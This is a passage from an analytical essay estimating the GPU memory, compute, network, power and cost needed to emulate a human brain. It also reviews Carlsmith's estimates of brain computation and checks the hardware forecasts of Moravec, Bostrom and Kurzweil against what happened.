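The larger saving comes from event-driven updating. In theory it saves a factor of 44, but djbinder assumes 10 to 50, with 25 as the central value, to allow for two sources of delay. GPUs are inefficient at reaching scattered synapses, which slowed a single-GPU benchmark about threefold, and they must also wait for spikes from other GPUs. djbinder estimates that this waiting slows the simulation by a factor of two to five, but that is a guess, because no one has published a benchmark on tens of thousands of GPUs.

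The other reduction comes from using 16-bit arithmetic, which the H100 does twice as fast as 32-bit. Together, the two lower the requirement to between 3 × 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s.

The appendix converts its central value, 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, into about 5,000 H100s. The conversion counts the benefit of 16-bit arithmetic twice, once by halving the number of operations and again by doubling the GPU's speed. The correct figure is about 9,000. The mistake doesn't affect the essay's answer, because memory requires more GPUs than arithmetic does in either case.

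### Where the missing memory went

The essay's main text gives a memory requirement of 3 to 5 PB and a range of 10,000 to 40,000 GPUs. These ranges don't match, because 3 PB would fill 37,500 H100s and 5 PB would fill 62,500.

The appendix closes the gap by deleting synapses.

| Case | Synapses deleted | Memory | H100s in the essay | Memory divided by 80 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | None | 3.5 PB | 40,000 | 44,000 |
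| Central | A moderate share | 2 PB | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| Optimistic | A large share | 1 PB | 10,000 | 12,500 |

According to the main text, this pruning could reduce the number of GPUs below the 10,000 to 40,000 range, although two of the three cases already include it.

Synapses vary greatly in strength and many are weak, so pruning the weakest 50% to 90% might not change a neuron's input very much. According to the appendix, nobody has validated this for biophysical brain simulations. Pruning also fits badly with the decision to include plasticity, because learning can make a weak synapse strong. An emulation without its weak synapses might behave normally for a while and then learn differently from the original brain.

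The unpruned figure of 44,000 H100s is therefore a better central estimate, but it may still be too low. It assumes that the plasticity variables can also be stored in 16 bits. If they need 32 bits to record small changes, memory rises to 4.5 PB, which would require 56,000 H100s. The neurons and their delay buffers would also add about 0.2 PB, at 2.2 kilobytes per neuron.

Routing tables could take much more memory. If the brain were a random network spread over 44,000 GPUs, nearly every synapse on a GPU would come from a different neuron. At 16 bytes per source neuron, the tables would add about 2.7 PB, though they could go in host memory.

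### The same brain on GPUs sold in 2026

Newer GPUs have more memory, so it takes fewer of them to hold the brain. The next table uses the 3.5 PB figure without pruning and the rental prices for 28 November 2026 from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| GPU | Memory | GPUs needed | Rent per GPU-hour | Total rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 43,800 | $2.95 | $129,000 |
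| H200 | 141 GB | 24,800 | $6.88 | $171,000 |
| B200 | 180 GB | 19,400 | $9.52 | $185,000 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 12,200 | $10.85 | $132,000 |

The newer GPUs reduce the number of machines needed but not the total cost. They rent for more mostly because they do AI arithmetic faster, but a brain simulation mainly needs memory, which is cheapest per gigabyte on the older H100.

The essay's estimate of $40,000 an hour assumes 20,000 H100s at $2 an hour each. Its central case needs 25,000, which would cost $74,000 an hour at $2.95 each. H100 prices also depend on how they are measured. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (October 2026) reported a median advertised price of $3.53, compared with $2.74 in completed deals. At those prices, the unpruned brain would cost between $120,000 and $154,000 an hour.

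For a long run, buying the GPUs would probably be much cheaper than renting them. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that SpaceX's AI campus in Memphis has 670,000 accelerators and cost $48.7 billion, or about $73,000 per accelerator. At that price, 12,200 GPUs would cost $890 million. Spread over five years of continuous use, this is about $20,000 an hour, before electricity, staff and repairs. A B300 probably costs more than the campus average, but renting one for a year at the November price would cost $95,000. Such high rents probably reflect a shortage of GPUs, so they are a poor guide to the long-term cost of an emulation.

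Rubin also has 288 GB of memory, so about 12,200 Rubin GPUs could hold the brain. But it has only twice the H100's 32-bit arithmetic throughput, so arithmetic is more likely to become the limit. In 32-bit precision, the arithmetic alone would need about 9,000 Rubin GPUs with the essay's central allowance for inefficiency and 23,000 with its pessimistic one, which is nearly twice as many as the memory needs.

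### Could it run at five times human speed?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts the top speed of an emulation at about five times that of a human brain. If 20,000 GPUs share 86 billion neurons, each GPU simulates 4.3 million. A five-compartment neuron takes 345 operations per step, so each GPU has to do about 1.5 billion operations per step. At the H100's 16-bit rate of about 130 teraFLOP/s, this takes 11 microseconds.

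In real time, a step lasts 100 microseconds. Updating the neurons takes 11 of them, which leaves 89 for synapses and communication. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds and leaves 9. At ten times, a step lasts 10 microseconds, so the GPU could not finish updating the neurons. At a hundred times, a message's round trip across the network would take up the whole step, so more GPUs would not help.

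Below that limit, adding GPUs might speed up the simulation. The figure of five applies to the smallest cluster that can hold the pruned brain. Spreading the same neurons over twice as many GPUs would halve the time each GPU needs to update its share. The rent would double, but if the speed also doubled, an hour of brain activity would cost the same.

The 11-microsecond estimate is for a GPU working at its peak rate, and it excludes the time taken to fetch the neurons' data. Each compartment has a voltage and at least three gating variables, so a five-compartment neuron has at least 20 changing values. Reading and writing them at 2 bytes each moves 344 MB per GPU in every step, which takes an H100 about 103 microseconds. The simulation would then run slightly slower than real time. To go faster, the GPU would have to compute several steps for each neuron every time it fetched that neuron's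 data. With ten steps per fetch, moving the data would take about 10 microseconds per step, and the simulation could again run at five times real time.

The network is another obstacle. After the essay's moderate pruning, a neuron has about 1,100 synapses, nearly all on different GPUs if the connections are random. At one spike per neuron per second, each GPU has to send about 19 GB per second in real time and 95 GB per second at five times human speed. An H100's network link typically carries 50 GB per second, which is too little for the faster run. At three spikes per second, even a real-time run would slightly exceed the link's capacity. Keeping connected neurons together would reduce this traffic, though nobody has measured by how much for a whole human brain.

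Measured speeds give a check that doesn't depend on the essay's assumptions. At one spike per neuron per second, the brain has 170 trillion synaptic events per second. An RTX 4090 running the cortical microcircuit processes about 3.6 billion a second, so 47,000 of them could in principle run the brain in real time. At the Digital Brain's rate of 180 million a second per GPU, it would take 940,000. H100s have more than three times the memory bandwidth of the Digital Brain's GPUs. If they were faster by the same factor, about 280,000 would be enough, still six times the number needed for memory.

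Better software should narrow that gap. A simulated human brain needs 44,000 H100s to fit in memory. Until someone demonstrates the improvement on a large cluster, that figure is only an optimistic estimate of the number needed to run it in real time.

Speed also affects the cost more than the rental price does. If 44,000 H100s ran at five times human speed, simulating an hour of brain activity would cost about $26,000. If they ran 65 times slower than real time, as the Digital Brain did at its fastest, the same hour would cost $8.4 million. For comparison, djbinder puts the cost of a senior professional's work at $200 an hour.

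### The cost of the network

Michael Andregg, founder of the optical-computing company Fathom Radiant, put much more weight on communication in a 2023 talk on the computing needs of human brain emulation. Andregg divided the hardware into memory, interconnects and processors, and argued that estimates often overlook the interconnects. Network equipment then cost about $10 for each gigabit per second of capacity. Andregg also thought emulation might be easier than people assume if a circuit-level simulation is enough, and expected the requirements to fall over the following five to ten years.

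At $10 per gigabit per second, the H100's ordinary 400-gigabit link costs $4,000. Links for 44,000 GPUs would cost $175 million, or about 5% of what the GPUs would cost at Memphis prices.

Networking becomes a large part of the cost if the brain is more active or has to run faster. At eight spikes per second and five times human speed, the randomly connected network above would need about 6,000 gigabits per second for each GPU. At Andregg's price, that would cost $60,000 per GPU, nearly as much as the average accelerator in Memphis. Andregg's emphasis is therefore right for a fast emulation, but less so for a slow one with low firing rates.

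Zanichelli and colleagues agree that memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth, rather than processing power, are now the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains.

### Would the largest AI clusters be enough?

According to djbinder, the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues compares its 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s scenario with Colossus, the first AI cluster on the Memphis campus, and lists the cluster at about 10^20 FLOP/s. That is about seven times what the scenario needs, but the essay points out that the figure is the peak rate for multiplying matrices. A peak of 10^20 FLOP/s implies about 100,000 H100s, which together can do 6.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, about half of what the scenario needs. With event-driven synapses, however, the cluster would have ample computing power, and its 8 PB of memory could hold two copies of the simulated brain.

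Schons (2026), the project lead of the 2025 report, estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a mouse brain made of the simplest neurons would need about 20 GPUs and a human brain about 20,000. Schons expects the GPUs to spend most of their time moving data, even on much better hardware than the Digital Brain had. The human figure matches the essay's, but this isn't independent confirmation because the assumptions differ. Schons assumes simple neurons, 1 to 3 PB of memory and about 10^19 FLOP/s, while djbinder assumes detailed neurons, plasticity, event-driven updating and pruning. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 20,000 H100s can do only 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so Schons's estimate also depends on event-driven updating.

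The largest clusters are now far bigger than either estimate. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, call SpaceX's Colossus 2 the largest AI data centre in the world. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put its computing power at about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The unpruned brain would use about 3% of that. Even Huawei's Horinger site in China, with roughly 7% of Colossus 2's computing power, has about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

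An "H100-equivalent" measures speed at AI arithmetic, so the number of accelerators is a better guide to a cluster's memory. Even if all 670,000 accelerators in Memphis had only the H100's 80 GB each, they would have 54 PB in total, enough to hold 15 unpruned brains. With the H100's bandwidth, though, they would run one brain about 12 times slower than real time if the simulator read every synapse at every step.

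*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* also estimates how many emulations the world's GPUs could run. It uses a forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, enough for 2,000 emulations if each needs 20,000. Without pruning, they could run only about 900. Either way, the world already has enough GPUs for one human brain, though companies are using them for other work.

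### Power

A human brain uses about 1,760 kilojoules per day, or 20 watts, according to *Estimating the critical mass*. The Memphis campus draws 1.29 gigawatts for 670,000 accelerators, or about 1.9 kilowatts per accelerator, including its share of the other computing equipment. At that rate, 12,200 GPUs would draw 23 megawatts, more than a million times as much as the brain.

Estimating power from the measured energy per synaptic event gives a similar answer. At the RTX 4090's best figure of 0.074 microjoules per event, 170 trillion events per second would take 13 megawatts, and eight times as many events would take about 100 megawatts. The most efficient FPGA system would need 3.6 megawatts for 170 trillion events per second. The brain runs on 20 watts and uses about a ten-millionth of a microjoule per event.

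This large difference in efficiency has little effect on the budget. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, 23 megawatts costs about $1,900 an hour, less than 2% of the GPU rent.

### Which assumptions matter most

The last table changes one baseline assumption at a time, except where noted. The baseline is the unpruned brain on Rubin GPUs, with five compartments per neuron, 170 trillion synapses at about 21 bytes each, and event-driven updating at one spike per second. It needs about 12,200 GPUs.

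The level of biological detail affects the estimate by far the most, followed by the update method. Communication and firing rate together can also change it more than tenfold. Different assumptions about memory, including the number of synapses and the size of each record, mostly change it by a factor of two or less.

| Changed assumption | Rubin GPUs | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
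| About 10,000 compartments per neuron, as in Sandberg and Bostrom's level 5 | 77 million | 6,300 times more |
| Every synapse read and updated at every step | 1.8 million | 150 times more |
| Events processed as inefficiently as in the Digital Brain, at eight spikes per second | 390,000 | 32 times more |
| The same inefficiency, at one spike per second | 49,000 | 4 times more |
| 700 compartments in each cortical neuron | 61,000 | 5 times more |
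| 350 trillion synapses | 25,000 | 2 times more |
| Plasticity variables kept in 32 bits | 15,600 | 1.3 times more |
| No learning, 12 bytes per synapse | 7,100 | 1.7 times fewer |
| Weakest half of the synapses deleted | 6,100 | 2 times fewer |
| Weakest 90% deleted (neuron arithmetic then sets the limit) | 2,300 | 5 times fewer |

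## Does matching the brain's abilities take as much hardware as simulating it?

Matching the brain's abilities probably takes far less hardware than simulating it in biological detail. The hardware needed for a faithful simulation is only an upper bound, because a program can perform the same tasks without copying the brain's mechanism.

Computer chips show how loose such a bound can be. Carlsmith imagines someone estimating the computing power of a V100 GPU without understanding how it works. The chip has about 20 billion transistors and its clock ticks about a billion times a second, so counting one operation per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The V100 actually performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, 200,000 times less. Programmers have also simulated an old microprocessor, the 6502, transistor by transistor. The simulation ran a thousand times slower than the original chip, even though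 the computer running it had a much faster clock.

Counting neurons and synapses can also give too low an estimate of the hardware needed if much of the brain's computation happens inside its cells.

Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge. A builder who counts the bricks in an existing bridge learns how many are enough, but not the fewest that would do. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on the study, expected the brain-based estimate to be close to the minimum for at least some tasks, those for which the brain's method is nearly the most efficient and uses most of the brain.

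### Four ways to estimate the requirement

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods. The table splits the functional method in two because its results vary so much with the part of the brain chosen.

| Method | How it works | FLOP/s for a whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Add up the operations needed to model the brain's cells in enough detail to perform its tasks | 10^13 to 10^17 |
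| Functional, visual cortex | Start from an AI system that does part of the region's job, then scale up | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Functional, retina | Start from neural networks that predict the retina's output, then scale up | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Physical limit | Calculate how many operations the brain's energy supply could pay for | At most about 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication | Estimate how fast the brain moves information, then assume a computer's balance of communication and arithmetic | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

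Carlsmith puts the odds at better than even that a computer doing 10^15 FLOP/s could match a person's abilities if someone wrote suitable programs for it. He sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required.

The mechanistic method gets the most weight. It starts with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second. These firing rates are lower than many recordings suggest, partly because electrodes tend to pick up the more active cells. Spikes also take energy, and one study estimated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more than the whole brain normally consumes.

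At the low end, each event takes one operation, which adds the synapse's strength to the target's voltage. At the high end, it takes 100, which covers 40 operations for the rise and fall of the synapse's conductance plus a margin for anything else. Multiplying events per second by operations per event gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Working out when each neuron fires takes a similar amount of computation. Doing this for 100 billion neurons takes 10^13 FLOP/s if each is a simple threshold unit updated every 10 milliseconds, about 10^15 if each is an Izhikevich neuron updated every millisecond, and about 10^17 if each is a one-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neuron. Carlsmith allows up to 100 more operations per event for learning. He expects glia, neuromodulators and other signals to add little.

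The mechanistic estimate is therefore an estimate of the computation needed to simulate the brain with only as much detail as the tasks seem to require. The event-driven simulation of a brain of point neurons needs 8.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s, well within the estimate's range. Most of the gap between 10^15 and the 10^19 FLOP/s of the 2025 emulation scenario comes from leaving out biological detail and skipping idle synapses. A more efficient way of doing what the brain does would lower the requirement further.

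The physical limit comes from Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy for erasing one bit of information at k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so the brain's 20 watts is enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. If every floating-point operation erases at least one bit, 20 watts can power at most 7 × 10^21 operations per second. The limit is not strict, because a computer can in principle do long calculations while erasing very few bits. Several of the experts were still confident that the brain's abilities need far fewer FLOP/s than this.

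For the communication method, Carlsmith repeats an estimate by the research group AI Impacts without checking it. The group estimated how many signals cross the brain's connections each second, then converted that into an amount of arithmetic using the ratio of communication to arithmetic in a few computers. The result is too high if the brain does more communication per unit of arithmetic than those computers do.

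### Counting memory as well

Carlsmith studied FLOP/s because his colleague Ajeya Cotra needed that number for a forecast of AI progress. The estimate assumes enough memory and bandwidth to keep the arithmetic units busy, so we can't tell from it which real computers could match a brain.

The answer depends heavily on how much memory the program needs. Eight Rubin GPUs could supply 10^15 FLOP/s at their 32-bit rate. But if the program had to store one byte for each of 170 trillion synapses, it would need 170 terabytes of memory, which would take about 590 Rubin GPUs. One byte can hold a synapse's strength but leaves no room for a list of targets.

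Those 590 GPUs could do enough arithmetic for about 77 brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each. AI companies use this kind of spare capacity by serving many conversations from one copy of a model. Many copies of an artificial mind could share one set of synapses in the same way, as long as they didn't learn different things.

### Reasons to think the figure is too low

The role of dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, is probably the largest uncertainty in what makes a neuron fire. Simulating a whole brain with deep networks like those trained to imitate a single cortical neuron would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, though much smaller networks have since imitated the same cell.

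Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, suggested why a neuron's branches might add little computation. Suppose a point neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and passes the sum through one nonlinear function, such as a threshold. If the function takes ten operations, the total is 1,010. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and apply their own function before the cell body combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120. A branching tree can't have more of these functions than inputs, so the total can't grow more than about elevenfold.

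That argument assumes the program processes every input at every time step. In an event-driven program, updating 100 or 1,000 branches at every step could multiply the total computation by a similar factor. The neuroscientist Eric Jonas told Carlsmith that active dendrites could conceivably add one to five orders of magnitude to the computation needed for a simple model of a neuron.

The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate because nobody knows how the brain learns. Gradient descent, the method that trains AI models, roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. Konrad Kording, another neuroscientist, suggested that the brain may learn by adjusting its ion channels as well as its synapses, and it has far more channels.

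Energy use gives some evidence that learning doesn't take a very large amount of computation. More than half of the neocortex's energy goes to ordinary signalling, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. But energy is a poor guide to how much computation it takes to simulate chemistry, because a reaction that uses almost no energy can still take a lot of arithmetic to model.

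Much of the chemistry inside synapses takes seconds, and changes in gene activity take minutes. A process that slow can't do much computation per second, though a very large number of them running in parallel might still add up. Carlsmith leaves some probability for figures far above 10^17 because of these possibilities. The case for them is mostly that nobody can rule them out, and there is little direct evidence that the brain's abilities depend on them.

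### Could the same algorithm be much cheaper?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's learning algorithms, thinks counting synapses probably overstates how much information the brain stores by a factor of 100 to 1,000. For example, the brain might need 1,000 synapses to bring one fact into 1,000 different calculations, while a program could store that fact once.

Byrnes also describes a simplified neuron whose synapses work in clusters of ten. A cluster has an effect only if all ten synapses receive a spike at once, so it acts as one logical connection. A program could give each pattern of active neurons a serial number and look it up in a table, without representing the ten synapses. A chip can also use methods with many steps in a row, which the brain can't do because neurons are too slow.

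If Byrnes's factor is right, the 170 terabytes would shrink to between 0.17 and 1.7 terabytes, which would fit on one to six Rubin GPUs. Recordings of neural activity offer some support, since about ten variables can describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons. However, some of this apparent redundancy may protect the brain against noise, and some may serve functions that the recordings don't reveal.

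A computer engineer who works on AI chips disagreed with Byrnes. Assuming 68 trillion connections of one byte each, the engineer calculated that 17 H100s could do the arithmetic, but that storing the weights would take 68 terabytes, the memory of about 850 H100s. The engineer also argued that every patch of the retina needs its own copy of the processing algorithm in memory, but a GPU can store one filter and apply it to every part of an image.

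Byrnes replied that AI systems already handle language, images, speech and movement with 100 to 100,000 times less memory than 68 terabytes. But nobody has written a program that does everything the cortex does, so how much less memory it would need is still a guess.

### Comparing AI models with parts of the brain

The functional method starts from a program that already does some of a brain region's work. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories with roughly human accuracy by one common measure. It uses a billion operations per image. People can recognize about ten images a second, so matching that speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s.

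To scale this up, Carlsmith guesses that classifying images uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain's. He also guesses that a classifier as good as a person in every respect would need 100 times as much computation. Together these give 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain. He admits that both guesses are almost made up, and other values give anything from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

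Comparing image classifiers with the visual cortex has problems on both sides. Carlsmith likens it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces. Classifiers of that period did 40% to 45% worse on a test that controlled for common biases in photographs. The visual cortex does much more than classify images. In mice, for example, the neurons that respond to images also carry signals about the animal's movements.

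Artificial neural networks and the brain have some similarities. A network trained to classify images could account for 51.6% of the explainable variation in the spikes of neurons in a monkey's primary visual cortex, slightly more than a network trained on the neural data. Artificial networks and the visual cortex both seem to detect features such as edges. But Kording warned that such matches can have trivial explanations, and similar features don't imply similar amounts of computation.

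Copying a neural circuit can take far more computation than doing its job, as the retina shows. Neural networks that predict the spikes leaving the retina would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times as much as Hans Moravec's older estimate for detecting edges and motion. Part of the gap exists because the retina does more than detect edges and motion, but the networks may also be larger than necessary.

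Estimates based on language are low as well. Eric Drexler calculated in 2019 that Google's translation system needed 10^11 FLOP/s to translate a sentence every second. If this is 1% of what a brain does, the whole brain would need 10^13 FLOP/s.

A 2022 comparison of learning estimated that the brain's language areas perform about 10^24 operations over a lifetime, while training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 3 × 10^23. On some tests, the best language models could predict all the variation in brain recordings that wasn't noise. But by the comparison's figures, GPT-3 learned from about 80 times as much language as a person takes in, and it lacked a person's long-term memory and much of a person's reasoning ability. So the similar totals don't show that the two were equally capable.

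### What AI systems can do in late 2026

For some abilities, working AI systems that don't simulate biological neurons are now better evidence of the hardware needed than estimates from biology. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, though one mathematician disputes how much of the method was OpenAI's own.

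OpenAI hasn't said how much computation each agent used, so this estimate is rough. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) performs about two trillion operations per token. At 100 tokens a second, it needs 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a fifth of Carlsmith's central figure. Storing those parameters at one byte each takes a terabyte, compared with 3.5 petabytes for an emulation that can learn.

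So one agent can do advanced mathematics on a tiny fraction of an emulation's hardware, but hard problems can still take a lot of computation. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours add up to about a hundred years of agent time. At the rate above, they would together need 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, six times as much as a simulation of a five-compartment human brain with event-driven synapses.

Training a model takes much more computation than running it, but still little compared with emulating a brain. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Simulating the five-compartment brain would use 10^26 operations in ten years of simulated life, or in less than three months if the simulator updated every synapse at every step. The comparison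 is rough, because AI training mostly uses lower-precision arithmetic.

Carlsmith's question covers every cognitive task a human brain can perform, so success in mathematics isn't enough to answer it. How people learn is a large part of what remains open. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first 30 years. Training a model with nearly 10^26 operations takes about a hundred times as much arithmetic. The model learns many more facts than a person does, but it learns them from text that people wrote, so human brains had already done part of the work.

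Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms have contributed most to the recent growth in what models can do, so the hardware needed for a given ability keeps falling. But an emulation will need less hardware only if chips or simulation software improve, or researchers find more biology they can leave out.

### What the same work would cost

The 2026 essay that estimated 20,000 H100s for a human emulation also argues that emulations could never compete with AI on price. At 8 to 16 H100s per copy of a leading model, the same GPUs could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies. An emulation with no synapses deleted would need 44,000 H100s, enough to run 2,750 to 5,500 copies.

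The essay uses the example of a 2,000-word memo. An AI model writes it in about 3,000 tokens, which cost 3 to 9 cents at $10 to $30 per million tokens. An emulated person would need several hours, and four hours of real-time emulation at $129,000 an hour would cost about $516,000, millions of times as much.

This exaggerates the difference, because a model may write many tokens of reasoning before it answers. But even with a thousand times as many tokens, the memo would cost less than $100. For the same work, a senior professional at $200 an hour would also cost about 650 times less than an emulation running in real time, and about 130 times less than one running at five times human speed.

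Cheaper GPUs wouldn't close the cost gap between emulation and AI, because they would make both cheaper. Training a smaller network to imitate the emulation might narrow it. According to the essay, this could probably work for the next few seconds of a person's behaviour, but it is much less certain for months or years, because the emulation might have to run for that long to produce the training data. The smaller network would also inherit the inefficiencies of human thinking, while developers could design an AI system for the task from the start. An emulation would be worth its price only to someone who needed a particular person's memories, values or judgement.

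## When is brain-equivalent hardware forecast to arrive, and how have past forecasts fared?

Most forecasts of brain-equivalent hardware use the same argument:

1. Matching or simulating the brain takes X operations per second.
2. A computer that performs X operations per second will be affordable by year Y.
3. Brain-level machines will follow soon after year Y.

The first two premises give a date through a short formula:

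Y = Y₀ + T × log₂(X / C₀)

Here C₀ is the computing power the chosen budget buys in a starting year Y₀, and T is the time computing power takes to double.

The forecast date depends on the logarithm of X, so a large error in X moves the date only a little when growth is fast. If computing power doubles every year, a tenfold error shifts the date by 3.3 years. Forecasters have often used this point to defend rough estimates of X. The defense is weaker when growth is slow. With a doubling time of 3.5 years, a tenfold error shifts the date by 12 years and a thousandfold error by 35.

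### Three estimates of what it takes to match the brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina, because programmers had already written software that did some of the retina's work. By his estimate, the retina detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second.

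The estimate depends on the choice of scaling. In an earlier forecast, Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by size and got 10^13, according to *Robot Predictions Evolution*. Moravec also checked the 1998 figure against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of a general computer with a thirtieth of the brain's estimated power. Kasparov's brain would match that if it applied its power to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, which Moravec found plausible. The check is weak because nobody had measured that efficiency.

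Moravec thought human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. Computer performance seemed to be doubling every 12 months in the late 1990s, and he expected machines at that price in the 2020s.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) asked when the fastest supercomputer, whatever its cost, would be powerful enough to match the brain. He took Moravec's 10^14 operations per second as his lower estimate of the computing power needed. For his higher estimate, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, which gives roughly 10^17 operations per second. His assumed firing rate is about a hundred times the one spike per second used in recent hardware estimates.

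In December 1997, the fastest supercomputer performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, about six doublings short of Bostrom's lower figure of 10^14. Assuming that speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, Bostrom expected a supercomputer to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023 and one cent to buy it around 2037. These dates assume that computing per dollar grows at an increasing rate. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, Kurzweil wrote that computer speed per unit cost had doubled every three years before 1950 and every two years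 after that, and was doubling every year by the time he was writing.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, lowers the requirement to 10^16 for reproducing what each brain region does and gives 10^19 for simulating the important behaviour of every neuron and connection. By the appendix's growth formula, $1,000 would buy the larger amount by about 2031. But the book's main text, as reconstructed in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, forecasts that $1,000 will buy only 10^17 in the early 2030s.

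### What the hardware cost when the dates came

The next table compares these forecasts with what happened. The dollar figures are launch prices of NVIDIA graphics cards, based on 32-bit arithmetic, and exclude the rest of the computer.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, before 1998 | 10^13 | $10,000 by about 2020 or 2030 | $3,200 in 2010 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 in the 2020s | $1,900 in 2022 |
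| Bostrom, lower figure | 10^14 | Fastest supercomputer, 2004–2008 | Reached by 2005 |
| Bostrom, higher figure | 10^17 | Fastest supercomputer, 2015–2024 | Reached in 2016 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 around 2023 | $190,000 in 2023 |

Moravec's forecast was very accurate. Adjusted for inflation, $1,900 in 2022 is about $1,100 in 1998 dollars. A graphics card's operations are less flexible than the general instructions Moravec counted, but they suit the image processing he based his estimate on.

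By 2009 Moravec had become somewhat less confident in his forecast. A home computer ran at only about 10,000 MIPS (10^10 instructions per second), and he thought it would take another 20 or 30 years to close the gap. Grace (2015), of AI Impacts, found that recent hardware prices were still in line with the original forecast. Graphics cards may explain the disagreement, since one sold in 2009 could already do about a trillion operations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure for a home computer.

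Both of Bostrom's dates were right. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second by October 2005, as Bostrom noted in a postscript, and China's Sunway TaihuLight reached a peak of 1.25 × 10^17 in 2016.

Kurzweil's forecast price was too low by a factor of about 190. This comparison is a little unfair, because he assumed that computers would use simplified arithmetic for neural networks, at least 100 times cheaper than conventional calculation. The RTX 4090 card can do 660 trillion 8-bit matrix operations per second, eight times its 32-bit rate. At the 8-bit rate, 10^16 operations per second cost about $24,000 in 2023, still 24 times his forecast. The error came from overestimating the growth rate. Between 2010 and 2025, the 32-bit arithmetic that a dollar buys in a top graphics card doubled about every 3.5 years, but it hardly improved between the RTX 4090 in 2022 and the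 RTX 5090 in 2025.

### Dates for simulating a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gives the date when $1 million would buy enough hardware to run an emulation in real time at each level of biological detail. It uses two trends for processing power per dollar, which had grown tenfold every 3.7 years in supercomputers and every 6.4 years in ordinary computers. Memory per dollar had grown tenfold every 4.8 years.

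| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary-computer trend | Enough memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 | Before 2008 |
| 4, spiking neurons | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5, compartments and ion channels | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 | 2019 |
| 6, small molecules | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 | 2029 |
| 7, proteins | 10^26 | 2048 | 2093 | 2034 |
| 8, states of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2052 | 2100 | 2038 |
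| 9, locations of protein complexes | 10^30 | 2063 | 2119 | 2043 |
| 10, single molecules | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 | 2069 |

A budget of $1 billion would bring the processing dates forward by 11 years on the supercomputer trend and 19 years on the other. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is detailed enough.

Only the first few forecast dates have passed. The supercomputer trend was nearly right for level 3, whose requirement cost about $320,000 in graphics cards in 2010. It was much too optimistic for level 4, because 10^18 FLOP/s would have taken about $75 million worth of RTX 2080 Ti cards in 2019.

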